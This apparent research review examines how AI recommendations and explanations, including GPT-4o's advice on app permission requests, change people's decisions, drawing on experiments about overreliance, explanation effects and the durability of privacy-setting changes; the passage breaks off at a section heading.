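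Asking people to decide twice could itself distort the result, because some people stick to their first answer to look consistent. An influential set of experiments found little sign of this, but *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that there were only six, all with fairly professional survey-takers. A simple safeguard is to have some participants decide only once, after the advice. Researchers could also bound the demand effect, the tendency of participants to do what they think the researchers want, with a 2018 technique from de Quidt and colleagues. They would tell a few participants that they expect people to follow the assistant, and a few others that they expect people to ignore it.

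How many people would this take? Suppose 30% of those who see only a contradicting recommendation reverse their decision, and reasons raise this to 40%. Both numbers are guesses for planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 353 contradicted decisions

This holds if every decision comes from a different person. Suppose instead that each participant supplies four decisions, and that decisions from the same person are moderately correlated (0.3). Each group then needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many decisions, which is 671 decisions from 168 people. GPT-4o contradicted participants on about 30% of their decisions, so four contradictions would require about 14 requests per person, far fewer than the 52 in the original study. If a quarter of the participants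 drop out before the follow-up, the researchers must recruit 224 per group, or 896 in all. Halving the expected difference to five points would roughly quadruple that number.

Testing whether giving reasons adds more to advice to deny than to advice to allow would take about four times as many people as the basic experiment, even if the difference were ten points. At the $16.50 an hour that Groschupp and colleagues paid, with half an hour per person, participant payments would come to about $7,400 for the basic experiment and about $30,000 for the comparison.

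## Is it the explanation that changes minds, or the recommendation alone?

Several teams outside privacy research have compared showing people only an AI's recommendation with also giving them the reasons, a comparison that Groschupp and colleagues' permission study lacked. The recommendation alone changes many minds. The added effect of the reasons ranges from none to large, and in most of these experiments the reasons don't make people much better at telling good advice from bad.

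### Predicting which students will drop out

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like the permission study. It used the full two-step procedure, so it recorded actual second decisions. The 283 participants, recruited on Prolific, each judged 15 real cases from a Portuguese dataset of university students. For each student, they saw a table of grades, credits, family background, tuition and debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction and made a final choice.

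Of these participants, 72 saw the prediction without reasons. The others also saw which facts about the student had counted for or against the prediction, shown as red and green highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. The researchers deliberately limited its accuracy because even simple models got more than 95% of cases right, which left too few mistakes to study.

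When the AI contradicted them, people switched their answers 42.9% of the time. This is a little below the 49% agreement in the permission study, but here the figure counts only changed answers. When the AI agreed with them, they switched only 0.68% of the time. People therefore seem to rarely change their answers on their own when asked again within seconds, although the AI's agreement may also settle doubts that would remain if they were simply asked again.

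Because every prediction had a correct answer, Spillner and colleagues could also measure overreliance. People switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 34% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but they would have scored 73% by copying the AI every time.

### What "6.5 times as likely" means

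The written explanations had the largest effect. Spillner and colleagues report that people who read one were "6.5x as likely to switch" as people who saw no explanation. That can't be literally true, because if 40% of people switch without an explanation, 6.5 times that rate would be 260%.

The 6.5 is an odds ratio. The odds of switching are the share of people who switch divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Starting from a 40% switch rate without an explanation, the calculation is:

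odds without an explanation = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

odds with a text = 0.67 × 6.54 = 4.36

share who switch with a text = 4.36 ÷ (1 + 4.36) = 81%

So the text would roughly double the number of people who switch, which is still a large effect. But the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.0 to 21.7, which corresponds to a switch rate between 57% and 94%. Bar charts had an odds ratio of 4.9 with a similarly wide interval, and highlighting had no clear effect.

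The 6.5 also applies only to people who said they had no experience with AI, who are the statistical model's reference group. For people with experience, the model multiplies the figure by 0.28, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. That would raise a 40% switch rate to 55%. The raw data show the same split. Among people who read texts, those without AI experience switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Those with experience switched 37% of the time when it was wrong and 51% when it was right. The smaller effect is therefore a better guide for populations where most people have used AI.

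Another reason for caution is that Spillner and colleagues collected the data in two rounds. The first tested no explanation and highlighting, and the second tested texts and bar charts. In the first round, the researchers fixed the AI's predictions in advance and worked backwards to the reasons, while in the second they used a real, deliberately weakened model. Some of the difference between texts and no explanation could therefore come from the change of AI or from a different set of participants.

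### How little people read

In the second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers had expected careless participants to do badly, but people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, against 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because the quick decisions were the easy ones.

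The hidden instruction was in the easiest case of the set, and everyone who saw it had already given the answer the AI then recommended. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. The test therefore shows that people skip an AI's reasons when it agrees with them, but provides little evidence of how closely they read when it disagrees. This may help explain why participants in the permission study accepted 99.4% of the explanations that supported their own decision, since many had no reason to read them closely.

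People who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Most people spend very little time on a permission pop-up, so if this pattern holds, their decisions should be easier to change than those of survey participants, who had time to think.

### When the recommendation was enough

In a study of moral advice, giving reasons made no difference to people's judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing. Some saw the advice with ChatGPT's argument, and others saw it with the argument cut. The analysis covers 1,269 people.

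When ChatGPT gave an argument with its advice, 70% of people advised to push thought pushing was right, against 27% of those advised not to. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The gap was 43 points with an argument and 54 without, but the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between reasoned and unreasoned advice. People who followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible when it came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant and use any advice as a way out, then find reasons for the judgment they have already made.

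These participants didn't record their own answers before reading the advice, so the study measures how much advice shapes a new opinion and can't show whether it reverses an old one. ChatGPT also wrote the advice in December 2022, when chatbots' arguments were probably weaker than they are now.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested the effects of an AI's recommendation and an explanation separately. They gave 27 master's students puzzles in which one panel of a grid of shapes is missing. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's choice raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from one to five, barely changed after they saw the AI's choice (3.66 to 3.61)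 but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

Explanations also made little difference in a study of hospital shift planning. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked 16 nurses and ward managers to accept or decline suggested changes to a shift plan. On average, they accepted 4.44 of six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The explanations were also only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and an experienced planner could probably work them out from the plan itself.

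Longer explanations changed more people's answers in an experiment on political news. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people label short news texts as left, center or right, then label them again after seeing the AI's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation. Among people who had first disagreed with the AI, 10 of 68 (15%) switched to its label after the short explanation and 32 of 76 (42%) after the long one. The odds ratio is 4.4, but the rate of switching was less than three times as high.

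No group saw the label alone, so the experiment can't show what the single sentence added. The AI also produced the two kinds of explanation separately, and its labels differed between them for eight of the 60 articles. Leaving those articles out hardly changed the effect on how often people changed their labels. People also became more confident after seeing the AI's answer, by about the same amount whether or not its label matched the news outlet's usual classification.

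These results would fit together if a bare recommendation is enough for people who have no firm view, while people who have already taken a position need reasons to change it. The puzzle solvers were wrong nearly two thirds of the time on their own, so they had little reason to hold on to their answers. Those who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. Nobody in the trolley study had committed to an answer beforehand, whereas people judging students or news had, and reasons seemed to matter to them. This is only a plausible reading, because no experiment has varied both the strength of people's views and whether they were given reasons.

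By that reading, a recommendation to deny access might be enough for someone who taps "allow" out of habit, but someone who has thought about Netflix's request for the microphone and wants automatic volume adjustment would need an argument, and might still allow access.

### Do reasons help people tell good advice from bad?

Explanations that make people switch more often would still be helpful if the extra switches happened mainly when the AI was right. Four recent experiments tested this by comparing people who saw reasons with people who saw none, while either controlling how often the AI was wrong or tracking its mistakes.

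Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions and answers from an invented AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with an AI that was right on 75% of them. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on six. The table shows how often people ended up with the correct answer when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

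| Experiment | AI right, no reasons | AI right, reasons | AI wrong, no reasons | AI wrong, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 69.9% | 74.6% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, picture puzzles | 64.8% | 62.0% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, law-school test | 62.5% | 89.2% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

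On the factual questions, people followed Theta more often when it gave reasons, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta's answer was correct, 71% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one.

The car buyers made slightly better decisions with explanations, and the odds of a correct decision rose by 16%. But they were no better at spotting bad advice. They simply followed the AI a little more, and the AI was usually right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the gain in accuracy from the explanations is:

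gain = *p* × 4.7 points − (1 − *p*) × 2.3 points

At *p* = 75% the gain is about 3 points. It would fall to 1.2 points if the AI were right half the time and to zero if it were right a third of the time. The one-third figure is approximate because the 2.3-point loss is small enough to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants that the AI's separate assessments of the photos and of the technical data agreed. These participants followed the AI more readily, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

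*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth experiment, in which 320 people predicted a person's income or a student's result. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI most often with the neutral explanation and less with the extreme one, whose exaggerated language may have put them off. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. With explanations, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, even though the researchers told them after every answer whether it was correct.

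Explanations may fail to sharpen people's judgment partly because they draw attention away from the thing being judged. In Rollwagen and colleagues' hospital study, staff wore eye-tracking glasses. When suggestions came with reasons, the median share of viewing time that staff spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share they spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Show me the evidence*, in which 208 people checked factual claims with an AI and could open the documents behind its verdict. People relied on the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed weak.

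### Why the law-school test came out differently

On the LSAT questions, people with explanations answered 72.5% correctly, against 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They did much better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and they also beat the AI, which scored 60%.

The likely reason is that people could check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow each step of the AI's argument and notice where it goes wrong. Most people can't check a claim about car prices or a student's prospects this way. They may see that the student's grades are low, but they can't tell whether low grades should outweigh a good attendance record.

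An accident in the experiment by Kim and colleagues gives similar evidence. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. When answers came without explanations, adding links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

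The LSAT result is promising but fragile. It comes from 20 students per group, all paid for each correct answer. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovering from the AI's mistakes, so one of the two is probably an error. In another of their experiments, 100 students solved picture puzzles, and the group with written explanations recovered from the AI's mistakes 16% of the time. That was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between those groups could be due to chance.

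### What carries over to privacy choices

These findings apply most directly to permission requests with a right answer, such as Airbnb's request for the user's location. There, an assistant should give reasons that people can check. Anyone can see that a search for a city doesn't depend on where they are now. But phone users can't check a claim that the company's developers handle data carelessly, so that kind of reason would probably make them follow the AI more whether or not it is right, as it did with the car buyers.

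When a request is a matter of taste, the table's "AI right" and "AI wrong" columns don't apply, and researchers can measure only how far an explanation moves people. The trolley and news experiments are the closest comparisons, but their results differ on how much the reasons matter. Both also concern judgments about the world, whereas someone deciding about their own microphone knows how much they care, and the AI doesn't. Krügel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred friends' advice on films and restaurants to strangers' advice, which suggests that people may resist an AI more on such choices.

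The student experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the reasons contributed in the permission study, where agreement with advice to deny was 61%. Dividing the odds of agreement by the experiment's odds ratio estimates what agreement would have been with the word "deny" alone. If the participants were like the people with AI experience, whose odds ratio was 1.8, agreement would have been 46% without the reasons, which added 15 points. If they were like the people without AI experience, whose odds ratio was 6.5, it would have been 19%, and the reasons added 42 points. If the trolley result applies, the reasons added almost nothing. The current evidence can't narrow this range enough to guide the design of an assistant.

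None of these experiments can explain why advice to deny access persuaded people more than twice as often as advice to allow it. Predicting that a student will drop out has no greater downside for a participant than predicting that they will graduate, whereas allowing and denying access have different downsides.

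## Why are people moved more often toward denying access than toward allowing it?

Participants in the permission study sided with GPT-4o in 61% of cases where it advised denying a request they had allowed, but in only 27% of cases where it advised allowing a request they had denied. Several things could cause that gap. GPT-4o may have pointed out a fact that people had missed, or reminded them of the privacy views they had written down at the start. Refusing may feel safer than sharing because it is easier to undo, and in a survey people lose nothing by refusing and look responsible. The people who denied a request may also have held firmer views than the people who allowed one.

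The study's data best support the last explanation, and the survey setting probably widened the gap. This ranking depends on indirect tests because no experiment has isolated any of these causes.

### The reasons participants ticked

After rating a recommendation, participants ticked their reasons. Those who agreed could tick that the assistant had considered their personal preferences, the app's functions or technical details, and those who disagreed could tick that it had not. Both groups could also tick "other". Participants could tick several reasons, so the table gives each reason's share of all the ticks in a row, not the share of people who ticked it.

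| Initial decision | GPT-4o's advice | Response | Preferences | App's functions | Technical details | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Agreed | 38% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Deny | Deny | Agreed | 44% | 34% | 22% | 0% |
| Allow | Deny | Agreed | 37% | 34% | 26% | 3% |
| Deny | Allow | Agreed | 22% | 46% | 31% | 2% |
| Allow | Deny | Disagreed | 32% | 33% | 17% | 18% |
| Deny | Allow | Disagreed | 54% | 23% | 8% | 15% |

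Groschupp and colleagues report that people who accepted advice contradicting their own choice most often ticked the app's functions, and infer that they may have lacked relevant information when they first decided. The app's functions also came first among people who accepted advice to allow access, but preferences led by three points among those who accepted advice to deny it.

The first row is a baseline, since these participants had allowed a request and GPT-4o agreed with them. They gave 63% of their ticks to the app's functions or technical details. Among people who gave up an "allow" after reading the AI's reasons, the share was 60%. It should have been higher than the baseline if new facts about the app had persuaded them. The share did rise, to 77%, among people who accepted advice to allow. Facts therefore seem to have mattered most when the AI advised people to allow a request,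 which was also when they were hardest to persuade.

The ticks are a crude measure because there was no box for "I hadn't thought of that". Advice to deny might also tell people more that they didn't already know, because a request usually includes the benefit of allowing access but not the reasons to deny it. When Netflix asks for access to adjust the volume, for example, people have to notice for themselves that the volume buttons do the same job.

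People care whether an app needs the data. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), 36 people looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when apps on their phones requested data. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, and they thought 53% of those were unrelated to the app's purpose. They considered 71% of the requests they would have allowed necessary for the app's core purpose. Need was the main test for both blocking and allowing, so an assistant that corrects a mistake about need should be able to persuade people to do either.

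### Reminders of what people had written

GPT-4o had read each participant's privacy statement, so its advice to deny could work as a reminder. Someone who had written that they keep their contacts private, and then shared them with Duolingo, might side with the AI to be consistent. The ticks offer modest support for this. Preferences make up 37% of them when people accepted advice to deny, and 22% when they accepted advice to allow. However, the 37% is no higher than when GPT-4o confirmed a decision, so the unusual group is the people who accepted advice to allow, and they seem to have done so despite their preferences.

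The advice also depended less on participants' statements than the word "personalized" suggests. For Instagram's request to use the camera after a like, GPT-4o recommended denial to every participant who decided on it, whatever they had written. For Snapchat's request to use the microphone to make signing up easier, it recommended denial to 98%.

The model's own leanings also showed in its personalized recommendations. Groschupp and colleagues looked at 31 app-permission pairs that more than two thirds of participants had denied. Without a privacy statement, GPT-4o recommended allowing three of them. The personalized version recommended denying those three only 35% of the time, compared with 91% for the other 28. A reminder can still work when everyone gets the same recommendation, because the explanation may quote the person's own views back to them. Researchers could test this by giving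 half the participants an explanation that leaves their statement out.

### When the advice was right in both directions

Comparing essential and sensitive requests gives a sharper test, because GPT-4o's advice was about equally good in disputes over both. It gave the expected decision 89% of the time for essential requests and 85% for sensitive ones, but participants sided with it in 36% of the essential disputes they rated and 53% of the sensitive ones.

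If people had responded mainly to whether the advice was right, they should have agreed with it at similar rates for essential and sensitive requests. If anything, the rate for essential requests should have been higher, because anyone can check that a phone call needs a microphone. The disputes differ mainly in direction. To follow correct advice, people had to grant essential requests they had refused, but refuse sensitive requests they had granted.

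Direction alone comes close to predicting both rates. Suppose that participants accepted 60.6% of all advice to deny and 27.3% of all advice to allow, the averages for the whole study, regardless of what the request was. The mix of advice in each kind of dispute would then give:

essential: 0.886 × 27.3% + 0.114 × 60.6% = 31%

sensitive: 0.854 × 60.6% + 0.146 × 27.3% = 56%

The actual figures, 36% and 53%, are within five percentage points of the calculated ones. The calculation is slightly circular because the study's averages include these same ratings, but it leaves little that correctness could explain.

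The 89% covers all 79 essential disputes and the 85% covers all 439 sensitive ones, but participants rated only some of these disputes. We therefore can't say how often people rejected advice that was right.

The other is that there are few essential ratings. With fewer than 80, the published figure of exactly 36.00% is possible only if there were 25, 50 or 75. If there were 25, chance could explain the difference between 36% and 53%. All nine of GPT-4o's mistaken recommendations could also be among those 25, in which case participants might have accepted as much as 56% of its correct advice. If there were 50 or 75, the difference would probably be real. The comparison supports the wider pattern, which is based on 611 ratings, but couldn't establish it on its own.

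### The people who had said no

The two kinds of disagreement also involve different people. Participants refused only 8% of essential requests, so those who disagreed with GPT-4o about them were a small and unusual minority. But participants allowed 45% of sensitive requests, so the people who disagreed with it about those were quite ordinary.

The refusals of essential requests seem deliberate. Only 2% of participants refused WhatsApp the camera for a video call, but 16% refused to give Tinder their location when setting up the app, even though it could not continue without it. This request and a location request from Booking.com accounted for about half of all refusals of essential requests. Someone who won't tell a dating app where they are has probably understood the request, and being told, correctly, that the app needs the location doesn't answer their objection. GPT-4o recommended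 granting 99% of essential requests, so it was bound to disagree with people who refused them.

The reasons people ticked for rejecting the assistant's advice fit this picture. When people rejected advice to allow access, 54% of their ticks were for the assistant ignoring their preferences, and only 8% were about technical details. People who rejected advice to deny access ticked preferences and the app's functions about equally often. People seem to have refused access more on principle and granted it more by weighing risks against benefits. Learning of a new risk can therefore change the mind of someone who was weighing the two, but a new benefit matters little to someone who refused on principle.

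There is evidence that people do not generally stick to their refusals. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier field study in which people's decisions about the same app and permission conflicted nearly half the time, for example when someone denied access and later allowed it. People's answers depend on what they are doing when asked. Participants in the permission study, however, reconsidered the same request within half an hour, and a refusal could easily last that long.

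The study did not measure how sure people were of their first answer, so how firmly they held it is an inference. The experiment on predicting student dropout gives some indirect support, since people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Asking participants to rate their confidence before they see the advice would be an easy and much better test. If people who were equally sure of "allow" and "deny" changed their answers equally often, differences in firmness would explain the gap.

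### What it costs to refuse

Wrongly refusing access looks safer than wrongly allowing it, because a person can grant a permission later but can't take back contacts that a company has already copied. This difference may well make advice to deny access easier to accept, though Groschupp and colleagues did not ask people whether a refusal felt reversible.

Their data allow a rough check. Some participants had chosen to allow access once, which already limits the exposure because the permission soon expires. If people accepted advice to deny mainly to avoid a lasting commitment, these participants should have accepted it less often than those who had allowed access permanently. They accepted it in 65% of cases, compared with 60% for the permanent group. With only 65 ratings in the allow-once group, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected drop. People who choose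 "only this time" may be warier to begin with, which would hide a small effect.

Survey participants also didn't lose the convenience that people give up when they deny access in real life, so they were probably more willing to accept advice to deny it.

Field studies show the same pattern. In early 2016, Wijesekera and colleagues modified the phones of 131 people and, over an average of 32 days, occasionally asked them whether they would have permitted an app's recent access to their data if given the choice. They said no to 60% of the requests. In the 2015 study with screenshots, where refusing also had no effect, the figure was 35%. When people answered real pop-ups in the 2017 field study by Bonné and colleagues, they denied only 16%.

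The three studies covered different permissions, and some of the accesses in the 2016 study happened while the app was out of sight, which people dislike. The studies therefore don't show exactly how much it matters whether people lose something by refusing. But they make it likely that many participants in the permission study would have been slower to accept advice to deny access if denying it had meant giving something up.

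Refusing a request had no real consequences for participants, but this can't fully explain why they moved more often toward denying access, because the same was true of essential requests and they almost never refused those. When a scenario made the loss obvious, such as a video call without a camera, they took it into account. The lack of consequences probably matters most for requests like Netflix's, where the loss is small and easy to forget. Participants' wish to look responsible to the researchers, a demand effect, may also have widened the gap a little.

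### Showing people the risk without advice

Some experiments have given people AI-generated information about privacy risks without recommending anything, which helps show whether the information alone makes people more cautious.

In the most direct study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 Americans installed an app that analyzed their own phone data. They first rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location. The app then sent ten of their photos, their current location, and their contacts and calendar entries to two of Meta's Llama models. About three minutes later, it showed each person five guesses about their life. One guess, based on a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug Concerta, was that the person was being treated for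 ADHD. Participants rated each guess, read the model's reasoning, deleted the app, and answered the original questions again.

Participants' comfort with sharing fell for all four types of data. For a participant with average reactions to the guesses, the odds of giving a more comfortable rating fell by 68% for photos, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts, where comfort had been low from the start. In an optional question at the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing data.

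How people felt about the guesses mattered much more than whether they thought the guesses were right. Participants rated 49% of the guesses as accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate. Radway and colleagues write that comfort with sharing fell most among people who found the guesses both accurate and uncomfortable, but their statistical model clearly supports only the link with discomfort. The odds of being comfortable sharing photos fell by 83% among people who were unusually uncomfortable with the guesses (one standard deviation below the average comfort score) and by 39% among those who were unusually comfortable. Accuracy had a small effect on the change in comfort for every type of data, and for three of the four types that effect could be due to chance.

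This resembles the permission study, where agreement followed the direction of the advice more closely than its correctness. The app gave no recommendation, but it was hardly neutral, because the researchers had instructed the models to look for sensitive facts and to pick the guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants saw no comparable examples of how sharing their data had helped them. The study also had no comparison group, and Radway and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers wanted it.

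A bare number can have a similar effect, at least when people imagine someone receiving it. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) studied estimates of how many people a Reddit post could describe. A post that reveals its writer is a woman in the United States fits about 170 million people, or about 11 million if she also says she plays tennis. Each of 44 Reddit users read three comic strips in which a character who wanted to post anonymously received such an estimate, and then wrote what happened next. The strips presented the risk in five ways, from the raw number to a label such as "moderate risk", but none explained how someone might use the details to identify the writer.

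In 98 of the 132 responses, the character became more aware of the risk. In 87, the character edited the post, and in 25 they gave up on posting, deleted the post or left Reddit. In 83 responses, the character needed more explanation than the tool gave. Only six responses showed relief, and at least two of those came from people who had misread the estimate. One took an estimate that the post fitted only 20 people to mean a one-in-20 chance of exposure, though such a small group makes the writer easy to find.

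The characters had good reasons to be afraid, such as an abusive former partner, so the stories probably overstate how cautious people would be about an ordinary post. The stories also show a limit of the permission study. Reddit users could respond to a risk by changing what they shared, and in 55 of the 61 stories where the character posted and stayed anonymous, the estimate had helped them do it. People usually have to either allow or deny a permission, so a warning that might otherwise lead them to share more carefully can only lead them to refuse.

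In two experiments published in 2014, before these AI systems existed, researchers made the risks of Android apps concrete by showing people private information from their own phones that an app could read once installed. Participants chose apps more cautiously, and the examples also upset them. Like the phone data study, this suggests that many people who grant access have not pictured what they are handing over. This is a kind of missed fact, but it concerns consequences, so the tick boxes for functions and technical details would not have captured it well.

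But risk information isn't always more persuasive than reassurance. *For Mobile Users, Positive Safety Messages More Effective Than Security Warnings* (Campus Technology, 2014) describes Purdue University research in which information about an app's safety influenced people's decisions to install it more than information about its risks. People in earlier research cited in *SCOPE* were also 12% more likely to grant a permission when they saw a reason for the request. So the gap in the permission study can't come simply from risk information being more persuasive.

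Most of this research measures feelings and intentions. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked people how comfortable they were with AI companies, advertisers and other parties using inferences about them. *Through Their Eyes* (2025) notes that many such studies don't examine what people decide to do with their data.

Researchers could test whether missing information or a preference for refusing explains the difference by giving every participant the same facts about a request's benefit and risk and varying only the final recommendation. If people still accepted "deny" more readily than "allow", missing information could not be the reason. If the gap disappeared, an assistant would be persuading people mostly by telling them about risks the request had left out.

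## Do people act on such advice outside a survey, and does the change last?

People do act on privacy advice on their own phones. In Carnegie Mellon University field studies published in 2015 and 2016, most of the changes people made lasted as long as researchers tracked them, which was days or weeks. These studies predate chatbots, so they used fixed alerts and simple statistical profiles where a language model's explanation would be used now. The newest evidence concerns AI agents that present users with one action at a time, and people's caution has held up much worse in that setting. The permission study checked phone settings only once, so it can't show whether a change lasts.

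### Daily alerts on 23 phones

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) reported a 22-day study of 23 people using their own Android phones. At the time, Android granted apps every permission they requested at installation, so most participants had never made a choice about any permission. A hidden tool called App Ops let people turn permissions off one by one.

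For a week the researchers only recorded what the apps did. They then told participants about App Ops by email and text message, and over the next seven days 15 participants restricted 272 permissions. In the last eight days the researchers added one full-screen alert a day. Each alert gave the number of times apps had used the person's location, contacts, calendar or call log, and named three of the apps. During those eight days, 16 people restricted another 122 permissions.

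The second number is smaller partly because people had already dealt with the obvious cases and partly because their interest had faded. The share of participants opening App Ops had fallen from 39% on the tenth day to under 10% by the end of that week. People made 95 of the 122 restrictions in direct response to an alert, and five participants who had restricted nothing in the first week with App Ops did so once the alerts began. The study had no comparison group, but the timing makes it hard to credit the change to anything else.

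Most alerts changed nothing. Participants ignored 41 of the 125 and chose to keep sharing in response to another 31. Only 17 alerts led to a restriction within ten minutes, but 14 of the 23 participants made at least one of these restrictions. The number of accesses caught participants' attention. One man, whose phone showed 4,182 uses of his data, said it felt like "being followed by my own phone".

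The restrictions lasted. Over both periods participants restricted 394 permissions and restored only seven, usually because an app had stopped working properly. One participant restored Facebook's clipboard access after he found he could no longer copy and paste. But people responded less to repeated alerts. Participants went to their settings in 23 of 41 cases when an alert about a given kind of data first appeared, but in only 11 of 41 when an alert about the same data appeared four days later. Almuhimedi and colleagues suspect that preferences don't change in four days, and leave open whether alerts would keep working over a longer time. They also cite a 2013 experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the choice could cancel the notice's effect.

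A permission can stay off for months because nobody touches it, while the concern that led someone to switch it off may be gone by the evening. To have an effect, an assistant's advice therefore has to come when the person can act on it.

### An assistant that recommended settings

The next Carnegie Mellon system was more like a modern assistant. *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested it with 72 people on their own phones. According to Spice, 49 of them had the assistant and 23 did not. The people with the assistant adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. Both groups then received daily alerts about what their apps were collecting, and the assistant group changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

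*To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), a draft from a few months earlier, described a trial with 51 people, of whom 29 used the assistant and 22 did not. (The final study may include some of the same people, since its comparison group is larger by only one.) The assistant asked up to five yes-or-no questions, matched each person to one of seven profiles built from the settings of 84 other Android users, and recommended permission denials that fitted the profile. People could tap a question mark beside an app to see an explanation. Only 16 of the 29 received any recommendations, because the others had given permissive answers or had none of the relevant apps. Those 16 accepted 123 of the 167 recommendations they received.

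On the day the assistant appeared, its group denied 7.2 permissions per person (208 in total), and the comparison group denied 4.6 (101 in total). The comparison group had the same tool for switching permissions off and received the same alerts. Over the next six days, it denied slightly more permissions than the assistant's group (1.8 per person against 1.2). By the end, people with the assistant had changed 8.6 settings on average and people without it 6.7. Chance could easily explain that gap, because there were few participants and they varied so much. A trial would need about 290 people per group to detect it reliably.

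The draft's introduction nevertheless claims stricter settings and greater comfort than in the comparison group, but its results support neither claim for the assistant group as a whole. The 16 people who received recommendations changed more settings than the comparison group. But they received recommendations because their answers were cautious, so they would probably have denied more even without help. Spice does report greater comfort among people with the assistant in the final study.

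### Adopting a setting and reversing a decision

The 78.7% and the 61% who agreed with advice to deny in the permission study measure different things. People can switch only if they have already made a decision, and most of the Carnegie Mellon participants had not, because their phones had allowed everything by default. Someone who had never wondered why a weather app reads the call log, and who accepts the advice to stop it, has adopted a setting without changing their mind.

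The assistant also had an easier task. It recommended what people with similar answers had chosen, so it mostly proposed choices its users were already inclined to make. The 78.7% includes all of those proposals, whereas the permission study's 61% counts only cases where GPT-4o contradicted the person. In the draft's version of the assistant, people could also accept the whole list at once, but to keep a particular permission they had to find it and switch it back. Status quo bias normally favors the apps, but with this design it favors the assistant's recommendations.

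The same caution applies to the 5.1%. It is good evidence that the recommendations rarely got in people's way, since they could grant a permission again at any time, but weaker evidence that they remained convinced. Leaving a setting alone takes no effort, and the daily alerts about how much data apps were taking gave people little reason to grant more access. A message from the app asking for its permission back would have been a harder test.

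### How large is the effect of a nudge?

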